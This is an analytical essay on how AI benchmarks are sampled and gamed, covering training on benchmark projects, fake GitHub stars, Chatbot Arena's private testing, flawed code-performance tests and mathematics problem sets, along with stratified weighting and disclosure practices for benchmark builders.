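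Outsiders cannot measure the failure rate without access to the model. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying that it needs such tests to develop tools for scientists, but it consulted the group on how to publish and included the number of problems attempted.

The most useful figure for someone deciding whether to use AI on a particular open problem would be the success rate on similar problems with a similar budget. A count of ten announced solutions doesn't provide that rate. A 9% success rate on 4,000 problems comes closer, but only if the new problem is similar to those 4,000.

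## Gaming a test whose items can be predicted

A developer can prepare for a software benchmark without seeing it, because its items often come from the same few popular projects as those in earlier benchmarks. *SWE-Perf* (2025), which tests whether agents can make existing code run faster, looked for tasks in the 12 projects of SWE-bench. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), which tests the same skill, uses nine projects, seven of which were already in SWE-bench or in the training collection SWE-Gym. One of the seven, pandas, supplies nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks. Anyone who trained a model on SWE-Gym in early 2025 was therefore preparing it for SWE-fficiency months before that benchmark came out, probably without knowing it.

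### Cheating, practice and improvement

Training a model on the test items and then reporting its score on them is cheating. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses that word for fine-tuning on the test questions, but counts training on other material from the same field as "not contamination". *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) is stricter, noting that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may only have to recognise a familiar pattern.

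Targeted practice means training on the projects or kinds of task in a test, but not on the test items themselves. It should help with new tasks from the same projects. Cheating should help only with the test items, while ordinary improvement should help with other projects too.

*SERA* (2026), which presents a low-cost method for training coding agents, documents in detail a case of practice on a benchmark's projects. Its developers generated training tasks from Django, SymPy and Sphinx, which together supply 70% of SWE-bench Verified. They told a stronger "teacher" model that a randomly chosen function had a certain type of bug, and let it change the code. The teacher then described the change and tried to reproduce it from the description. A smaller model learned from recordings of both attempts. The aim was legitimate, since companies could use the method to adapt a model to their private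 code, and the three public projects stood in for that code.

After training on 8,000 Django recordings, the smaller model solved 52.2% of the Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 45.6% after training on 10,000 recordings from many projects. Django supplies almost half of the benchmark, so this 6.6-point gain alone would raise the overall score by about three points. On SymPy, the specialised model scored 51.1% and the general one 48.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

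These gains may be slightly too high. The developers tried three ways of filtering the recordings and, for each project, reported the one that scored best on the benchmark. With no filtering, the specialised models scored 49.9% on Django and 46.7% on SymPy, and the SymPy score was below the general model's. The training tasks also came from five versions of each project, spread over the same years as the benchmark's tasks. Later versions would normally include the fixes for earlier bugs, so the model could have seen some corrected code without seeing the bug reports.

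*SWE-smith* (2025) avoided that leak by training on a version of SymPy from just before 2022 and testing on later SymPy tasks. A small model trained on 700 SymPy recordings solved 21.2% of them, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 700 recordings from 100 projects. Extra SymPy training raised a larger model's score from 33.3% to 42.4%. Both specialised models did slightly worse in general, as expected from targeted practice. But the test had only 22 tasks, so each gain amounts to about two tasks.

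Training on a benchmark can also produce gains well beyond the items used. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model on 230 issues from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 270. Its success rate on those rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. It also rose by about 11 points on SWE-PolyBench and 18 on SWE-bench Pro, neither of which was used for training. Most of this looks like a general improvement in coding. However, the model solved no tasks in the harder DeepSWE, with or without the final stage of training.

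The kind of task can matter as well as the project. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) compares copies of the same model, each trained on a different public dataset. The copy trained on SWE-rebench data scored 68.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.4% for SWE-smith data and 62.4% for a second version of SWE-rebench. But it scored lowest of the three on Terminal-Bench, so a buyer who saw only the SWE-bench Verified scores would pick the wrong model for Terminal-Bench tasks.

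Some developers now check whether their training data and tests share projects. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) does this because knowledge of a codebase could carry over to the test, and because datasets label tasks so differently that matching labels would miss overlaps. It found one task from a SWE-bench project among 7,500 training tasks. *MindForge* (2026) found that five of its 562 training projects also supplied 17 tasks in its benchmarks. The model solved 11 of these tasks before training and 12 afterwards.

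In measurements so far, practising on a benchmark's projects has raised scores on those projects by a few points, and sometimes not at all. That is enough to change the order of closely ranked models, but not to explain a rise of 30 or 40 points. However, the measurements come mostly from small models and modest training runs, and a company trying to raise its score could spend far more.

### Fake stars

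People can also manipulate the popularity signal. Merchants sell GitHub stars in batches of 50 or 100, and some companies have offered gifts to anyone who stars their project. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) describes StarScout, a program built to look for such stars in GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024.

StarScout looks for two patterns. The first is an account that stars one project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again. The second is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more projects, with at least half of the group starring each project within 30 days. Merchants have trouble avoiding both patterns because they must use either new or reused accounts, and their customers expect quick delivery.

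Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so a project with some fake stars hasn't necessarily bought any. He and colleagues suspected a project of running a fake-star campaign only if it had gained more than 50 fake stars in a single month, more than half of its stars that month were fake, and at least a tenth of all its stars were fake. They found about six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects with suspected campaigns. In July 2024, the peak month, one in six of the projects that gained 50 or more stars had a suspected campaign.

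Outsiders can't prove that a star is fake, but there are good signs that StarScout works. It detected 81% of the projects in a known malware operation, and 90% of the projects it flagged had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. Judging by their names, most of the missing projects offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and probably existed to spread malware. In a sample of the flagged projects still online, 23% were spam or phishing. The largest legitimate categories were AI (17%), blockchain (13%) and software tools (13%).

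Buying stars did little for the projects in the long run. Hao He and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars in the next month and 0.03% more in the month after. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% and 0.15% more. After two months, projects that had bought stars gained slightly fewer real ones than expected. This doesn't prove that the fake stars put people off, since careless owners might both buy stars and neglect their projects.

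He and colleagues name no benchmark that included a project because of fake stars, so fake stars are a risk to benchmarks rather than a documented problem. One batch of 50 fake stars would easily clear the ten-star minimum of *NL2Repo-Bench*. It would not be enough for SWE-Gym, which also required more than 500 pull requests and 100 contributors, according to *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. Those are much harder to fake, and 84% of the projects with suspected fake stars were active for less than ten days. A developer who wanted an unfair advantage would probably find it easier to train a model on Django than to make an unknown project look popular.

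### Problem lists as targets

In mathematics, people can work directly on the test items. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) calls an open-problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". Such lists exist to attract effort from students and researchers. With AI, someone who knows little about the subject can now attempt every problem on a list.

Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, asked Claude which three problems from a list of open problems in algebraic combinatorics looked most suitable for an AI system, then set Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to work on them. His own contribution was mostly variations on "Keep going!" The systems reported solving two of the problems within a couple of hours each and making some progress on the third. Anderson had not checked the solutions carefully, but said he might well have judged the papers worth sending to referees.

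Claude had picked the problems that looked easiest, so its two solutions in three attempts don't give a success rate for the whole list. More important for evaluators, Anderson predicts that many people will do the same, because anyone can. After that, the problems still open on a public list will be those that a great many attempts failed to solve, while the solved ones will partly reflect how much computing people used on the list, so neither group will be a fair sample of open problems in general.

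New problems may not replace the old ones quickly. In a post of 8 September, Tao (2026) compared mathematics to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but most teach nobody anything. They may be far too easy, impossible with known methods, or unconnected to other questions. A test that replaced its solved problems with ones like these would stay the same size but no longer measure progress on questions mathematicians care about.

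Later in the thread, which Willison (2026) quotes, Tao warned that researchers now have a reason to stop sharing promising directions, because others could use AI to finish the work first. If they stop, public lists will lose many of the problems that experts consider most promising. Tao was describing incentives and had no measurements, so it's too early to know how much mathematicians are holding back.

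### Choosing the best of 27 models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million contests on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, and found that the questions were more predictable than they seem. In each contest, a visitor types any question they like, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Such open questions should be harder to prepare for than a fixed list, but in one sample, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came back word for word in January.

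Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that the site let companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and release only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good, because some get more favorable votes by chance. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. But a company that can pick the higher score benefits from it. With margins of that size, the higher-scoring of two identical models would on average score about 6 points above its true level, and the highest-scoring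 of 27 about 20 points above.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The site's operators say their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could use it. They also object to a simulation in which testing ten versions added about 100 points. They say the result depends on how much the simulated models differ, and that Singh and colleagues chose that figure arbitrarily. Another passage in the paper puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 versions, which is inconsistent with the first result. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

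LMArena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but real differences between versions remain. If one of 27 versions has a style that Arena visitors like, it will keep its high score however many people vote, though it may be no better at other work. LMArena regards helping companies find their best model as a benefit. That is reasonable if Arena visitors want the same things as the model's eventual users, but less so if the score is meant to represent general ability.

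The operators had first replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, which Willison found disappointing. But a company can still choose which model to release after seeing the private scores. LMArena later promised that if a company has tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

Singh and colleagues also measured what a company could gain by training on Arena conversations. They trained three copies of a model on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

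| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, which is much stronger evidence of targeted practice than any of the coding experiments. LMArena objects that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show how people on the site would vote. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why the same training didn't help on MMLU. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but another company could easily repeat their experiment.

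### Whether attention protects a popular test

These examples also support using popular tests, because more people examine them and somebody is likely to find the flaws. Equally bad items in an obscure test could go unnoticed for years. Researchers studied two million Arena contests because the leaderboard mattered, and the operators then agreed to change some of their rules. Chen and colleagues, who disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified, list about ten efforts to extend, correct or re-examine SWE-bench, including one that labels its tasks for clarity and test coverage.

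In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, a separate team (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked how well this works for SWE-Perf, SWE-fficiency and GSO, three tests of making code faster. Each item in these tests includes a reference solution, a real change that made the program faster. The team ran all 740 reference solutions three times on each of four types of computer, then applied each test's own rule for which items to include.

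| Benchmark | Projects | Tasks | Reference faster in all 12 runs | Task met the benchmark's rule in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 10 | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 9 | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 9 | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Passing all 12 runs is a strict standard, and a task that fails once may still be useful. But SWE-Perf's problem goes beyond chance variation on one machine. Its typical reference solution changed the running time by only 0.03%, so an agent that matched the expert would have made almost no improvement.

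The team also found that rankings depended heavily on the scoring rule. GPT-5 came second of eight agents on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the expert's to get a ratio r, and calculates

score = number of tasks ÷ sum of (1 ÷ r).

A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, while a complete failure can add as much as 1,000. Each agent's ten worst tasks out of 498 accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of its sum. Capping the penalty so that no task could add more than 2 changed the rank of six of the eight agents.

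This audit is good evidence that people find the flaws in prominent benchmarks fairly soon, since the team stopped collecting data in April 2026, nine months after SWE-Perf appeared. But all three tests had already passed peer review at leading conferences, and two had public leaderboards. Of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that met their benchmark's rule in every run, 384 already had a public solution at least as fast as the expert's. Similarly, when OpenAI published the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly get.

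Openness seems to matter as much as popularity. The team could check the rankings on GSO and SWE-fficiency because both had released agents' results for each task. SWE-Perf, the benchmark with the weakest tasks, had released nothing comparable. Rerunning tasks also can't show which kinds of software a benchmark leaves out. The three benchmarks use nine or ten projects each, and even if all 740 reference solutions had worked perfectly, the audit would not have shown how agents perform on other projects.

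## Ways to build a more representative sample

### The case for popular items

An evaluator who drew projects at random from all of GitHub would get mostly junk. Maj and colleagues argue against choosing projects by stars, but they still wanted to exclude projects that no researcher would study. They required only 100 lines of code, ten recorded changes, and seven days between the first change and the latest. These minimums removed 71% of their Java projects and 55% of their Python projects. (Their wording could mean that they removed only projects that missed all three minimums, but over half the projects in each language have more than 100 lines, so missing one must have been enough.) They also cite research in which up to 95% of the code files in some languages were copies of other files. Choosing by stars reduces the copying but doesn't eliminate it.

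Obscure items are also often badly stated. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, but some of the counterexamples only exploited a missing condition. One was a graph with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample", and another was the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures probably never meant to include such cases. If the conjectures had been famous, somebody would have noticed the missing conditions long ago.

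Some obscure problems may also have answers that nobody cares about. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. An earlier team had told Gemini to pick them from a pool of 2,649, asking for problems that were interesting and suitable for automated proof but not famous. Adamczewski describes the conjectures' mathematical significance as uncertain. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and 47% are about sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no links or references.

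Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of a random 100 of these conjectures, with a budget of $200 each. It solved none of the 68 in FrontierMath Erdős, despite a larger budget. Anyone who knew only the first result would badly overestimate how much the model could help with the problems mathematicians work on. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that most of the 68 have received much attention in recent decades, so a solution to one would very probably contain important new ideas. Leaving out forgotten problems is not a bias if the target population is the open problems that mathematicians care about.

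This is a good argument for excluding junk and for deciding which problems matter, but a much weaker one for using star counts to do either. Maj and colleagues report that requiring at least ten stars removes 98% of Java projects. Since 29% of the Java projects clear the low bar, the star requirement must remove at least 93% of those that do.

### A protocol for choosing projects

Maj and colleagues propose that researchers write down five things before studying a large collection of software. A hypothetical benchmark of bug fixes illustrates each one.

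1. The population hypothesis describes the projects that the results should apply to. For the imagined benchmark, it could be "bugs reported in the first half of 2026 in Python programs that a team maintains on GitHub". A phrase such as "real-world software" would be too vague to check.
2. The frame oracle is a procedure, ideally a program, that decides whether a project belongs to that population. It should use properties of the project itself, not outsiders' reactions to it. The builder might require 80% Python code, 5,000 lines, a year of history, two developers and 100 recorded changes. Maj and colleagues give a very similar example for JavaScript.
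3. The sampling strategy says how to pick projects from those the oracle accepts. The builder could draw 300 at random, publish the seed (the number that lets others repeat the draw), and then draw one bug from each project.
4. The validity argument explains why these steps should give a representative sample and where they might not. The builder could read 100 accepted projects and 100 rejected ones, and report how often the oracle was wrong.
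5. The reproduction artefacts let somebody else rerun the selection or change it. They include the program, the seed and a saved copy of each project, because projects change and disappear. In the list that Maj and colleagues started from, 17% of the addresses were already dead.

The protocol takes far more work than searching GitHub by star count. GitHub has no complete index of its projects and no way to search by lines of code or number of developers. Maj and colleagues had to build a database of more than two million projects from a public catalogue that has since shut down.

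A bigger expense comes after the draw, because many of the chosen projects won't run. If the setup tool behind SWEE-Bench is a guide, only about 22% would install automatically, so the builder would need to draw nearly 1,400 projects to end up with 300. Those 300 would again be the easy ones to install, which would bring back part of the popularity filter. Pollsters have the same problem with people who don't answer the phone. A builder with a limited budget could sensibly pick some of the failures at random, pay engineers to get them running and write the missing tests, and see whether models do worse on them.

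No protocol can supply a list of private business code, so a builder who works from GitHub can't claim to represent it.

### Strata and weights

A builder who wants both popular and obscure items can divide the target population into strata, such as bands of star counts, and sample each one separately. Suppose 500 of 10,000 tasks come from popular projects. The builder draws 50 tasks from this group and 50 from the rest, and a model solves 35 of the popular tasks (70%) and 20 of the others (40%). The plain average of 55% is too high because popular tasks make up half the test but only 5% of the population.

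The usual correction gives each result a weight of 1 divided by the item's chance of selection. Survey statisticians call this inverse-probability or Horvitz–Thompson weighting, after a paper of 1952. Each popular task had one chance in 10 of being drawn and each of the others had one in 190, so the estimate is

(35 × 10 + 20 × 190) ÷ 10,000 = 41.5%.

Each popular task in the sample therefore represents ten tasks, and each of the others represents 190. The resulting estimate matches the true rate in the earlier worked example, which had the same success rates and population shares. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that this kind of estimate is unbiased however the population is divided into strata and the items are allocated among them, provided that every stratum supplies at least one item and the items within each are drawn at random.

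The price is precision. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(0.05² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50 + 0.95² × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) = 0.066,

or 6.6 points. For 100 tasks drawn at random from the whole population, it would be 4.9 points. The builder has spent half the test on a group that barely affects the total, and the 100 tasks estimate the overall rate about as well as 56 random ones would. In return, the builder learns much more about the popular tasks and about the gap between the two groups.

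| | Estimate | Standard error, 50 popular and 50 others | Standard error, 100 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 41.5% | 6.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Popular tasks | 70% | 6.5 points | about 20 points |
| Other tasks | 40% | 6.9 points | about 5 points |
| Gap between them | 30 points | 9.5 points | about 21 points |

A random sample of 100 would contain only about five popular tasks, so a gap of 30 points could easily be chance, whereas the same gap with 50 tasks from each group almost certainly isn't. Evaluators need this gap to know how misleading the popular tasks are, or whether two models would swap ranks on the rest. Readers can also use it to weight the two groups to match their own work. A company whose work is half popular projects and half obscure ones should expect about 55%, not 41.5%.

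The builder can also split the test unevenly. With 20 popular tasks and 80 others, the standard error would be about 5.2 points for the whole population and 11.6 for the gap between the two groups, which is probably a better tradeoff than an even split for most purposes.

Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection, because they have no results to weight. If the builder had tested only the popular tasks, which make up 5% of the population, their 70% rate would contribute 3.5 points to the overall rate. The other 95% could contribute anything from 0 to 95 points, putting the true rate between 3.5% and 98.5%. Narrowing that range would require an assumption about the missing tasks or results on some of them.

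A very small chance of selection is nearly as bad as none. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) describes this problem in shop data, where analysts track niche products far less often than popular ones, so the weights become extreme. If the imagined test had 95 popular tasks and five others, each of those five would account for 19 points of the weighted score.

An evaluator who didn't control the selection has to estimate each item's chance of selection, and a poor estimate leaves most of the bias in place. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether a model's written reasoning matches how it reaches its answers. The measured rate was 50.7% over all the items, but about 58% over only those the model had answered correctly. Weighting by the number of steps in each item lowered the second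 figure to 56.4%, and a more flexible version lowered it to 55.5%. These corrections removed between 23% and 34% of the error, presumably because the chance of selection depended on more than the number of steps. Weighting by star counts could fall short in the same way if popular projects differ from others in some respect that the count doesn't capture.

Benchmark builders decide which tasks to run, so they can give every task a known, nonzero chance of being selected, as *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* points out. Adamczewski did this on a small scale by drawing the cheaper 100-item version of *OEIS Open* at random from the full 492. Sun's conjectures make up 36% of the small set and 37% of the full one. Fable 5 scored 44% on the small set, so Adamczewski could reasonably estimate that the best models would solve about 216 of the full set.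 That estimate still applies only to the conjectures that Gemini picked.

### Unpublished questions from experts

First Proof avoids public lists by using unpublished questions that came up in its contributors' own research. To put together the set of ten described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians from a wide range of fields for questions that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss a question with any AI system, except through a service that kept no data. They also wrote down in advance how new and how difficult they thought the argument was, and another specialist refereed each proof.

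The contributors then tried their questions on public models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a limit of 30 minutes. The project dropped two questions as a result, one because a model's answer followed directly from a published result and the other because a model found a paper that nearly settled it. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, a contributor, recalls that about 20 questions were in preparation. The organisers chose ten for the formal test, aiming to balance fields, places, and the contributors' own ratings of difficulty and novelty. Others, including Gilbert's, went into a separate set for the public to try.

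The ten questions cover subjects from computability theory to von Neumann algebras, and almost none of them could have been chosen for a test because they were famous. Their difficulty varies a lot. The counterexample for a topology question took its contributors a few hours to find, while a question about lattices took two people four or five months.

Each of the four AI systems had a day to answer the questions without human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times and check the results: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton.

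Together, the four systems passed seven of the ten questions, but one system accounts for nearly all of those passes. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by that system's makers, reports six passes, and a later comparison by First Proof implies seven. Moonshot cost the most to run, at $4,799, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro the least, at $117. The project can't reuse the ten questions because it has published the answers.

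#### What solicitation brings in instead

Asking experts for questions replaces the bias toward famous questions with several others. One comes from the rule that a question qualifies only if somebody has already answered it in eight pages or fewer. This excludes questions that need a long proof and questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. The systems also did best when a question resembled published work. Three of them solved a geometry question by adapting an earlier paper on Möbius bands by the question's contributor, sometimes line by line and without citing it.

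Another bias comes from who is asked to contribute. Most of the contributors work in the United States, which Abouzaid and colleagues attribute to logistics. A larger collection can have the same kind of bias. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* has 100 questions from 49 mathematicians, but 35 of the 49 took part in the same workshop.

Screening questions by testing them on AI models adds its own bias, because it selects for questions those models fail. In the bias formula, a question's chance of selection then falls as the model's chance of answering it correctly rises, so the score comes out too low. The effect on the whole set was probably small, because only two questions dropped out, but it may not have been equal for all four systems. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had failed all ten questions during screening. The other three relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the project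 couldn't screen because no version met the data-retention rule. Momus also had technical faults, so the screening's share in its poor performance can't be determined.

Even a well-chosen set of ten questions is very small. If the ten were a random sample of all such questions, a score of seven would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch, with proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine of the ten questions, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven with a single prompt. Each solved two more than in the previous batch. The underlying models had certainly improved, but a difference of two between separate sets of ten could easily be chance, and the new questions may have been easier or harder. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because both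 the questions and the scoring rules changed. Running one old system on each new batch would help distinguish better models from easier questions.

### Broad collections of open problems

In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to correct the sampling frame itself by compiling a much larger list of research problems, with 12,151 records from 62 sources. This is a far better frame than any one mathematician's memory, but 93.4% of the records are in mathematics, and three sources supply about 85% of them. A problem also still has to catch the attention of someone who keeps a list. One of the three main sources draws on the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians, where speakers appear by invitation, and another draws on the problem lists of specialist workshops.

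Evaluators also need to check the records before using them in a test. About half are labeled "open", which only repeats the source's description, and Yao and colleagues mark another 46% as "unassessed". Yao and colleagues did not remove duplicates, so a problem that appears on several lists has several chances of being drawn. This also favors popular problems, unless the evaluator merges the copies or gives each copy less weight.

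Yao and colleagues built their benchmark from 110 problems that were resolved in 2026 and 90 that are still open. Each resolved problem had to have been public beforehand, and its solution had to settle the exact question posed. A computer has checked a proof or an explicit example for 85 of the 110. All 200 problems also have a statement in Lean. One AI agent compared each statement with the original wording, and another looked for logical loopholes. First Proof, by contrast, needed about 30 people for ten questions. AI review makes a set of 200 practical, but the two agents may miss the same errors.

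Most of the published results come from a smaller set, HQ-50, which has 40 resolved problems and ten open ones. A script selected the problems by importance, recency and the reliability of the evidence. Caps allow at most one problem from any paper, 16 resolved Erdős problems and eight resolved problems from any area. Such caps would have stopped dvc from supplying more than half of SWE-EVO. But they don't make HQ-50 representative, because they don't correspond to the shares of any population.

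The importance rule had a large effect on the scores. Resolved problems normally needed a rating of at least 4, but the script let in three that were rated 3. Seven AI agents made a total of 28 attempts at each of the 40 resolved problems, either without any sources or with material from before 2026. They succeeded 53 times, and 44 of those successes were on the three exceptions, a success rate of 52% on those three and under 1% on the other 37. People had solved all three with short constructions, which may explain the agents' success better than the rating does. Even so, a slightly stricter filter would have excluded these problems and made the same agents look almost incapable of solving the rest.

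Resolved problems also become less useful as test items once agents can look up the solutions. With access to the live web, the best agent's total rose from seven to 27 of the 40 problems, but 167 of the 181 successes with web access came after an agent had opened a page with the published solution.

Jenne and colleagues came closer to a random sample of the questions mathematicians ask. They collected conjectures from new papers and used AI models to remove those that weren't open, which left 1,924. They then drew 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that a few papers with many conjectures couldn't dominate the sample. A conjecture that shared its paper with four others therefore had a fifth of the chance of being picked that it would have had as the only one in its paper. To estimate a rate for all conjectures, an evaluator could weight each result by the number of conjectures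 in its paper.

Their sampling frame still favours some fields. Most of the conjectures come from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry, although four other fields, including differential equations and numerical analysis, each produced more papers than number theory or algebraic geometry. Specialists in those four fields apparently state fewer of their open questions as conjectures. The solved problems that Jin and colleagues counted were concentrated in the same three fields as the conjectures, which may be partly because mathematicians in those fields write more conjectures down.

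The greatest weakness of the random sample is that no expert checked the answers. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each one and accepted 84% of them, which would mean that the models resolved about 52% of the conjectures. Nobody knows how many of the accepted answers a specialist would also accept. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a way to estimate this without refereeing all 125 answers. Evaluators sort items into strata by an automatic score, have people grade a random sample from each stratum, and weight the results by stratum size. A few dozen expert reviews could give a usable estimate for the whole set.

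### What a benchmark report should disclose

Maj and colleagues looked closely at how four published studies had chosen their projects. None of the four explicitly stated its population, its rule for what belonged, its sampling strategy or its reasons for thinking the sample was valid. Most of this information costs almost nothing to publish, since the builders must have made the decisions anyway. A report on a benchmark should give:

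- the target population, and whether each project, task or paper counts equally in it
- the source and date of the sampling frame, and the kinds of item it cannot contain
- every filter in the order the builders applied it, with the number of items before and after, including items they dropped because the software wouldn't run or because a model had already solved them
- the chance of selection in each stratum, or a plain statement that nobody knows it
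- the score and number of items in each stratum, and the largest share that comes from any one source
- for hand-picked items, who picked them, how the organisers found those people, and who paid for the work
- the random seed and a saved copy of the items, which the builders can hold back until after testing if the answers have to stay secret
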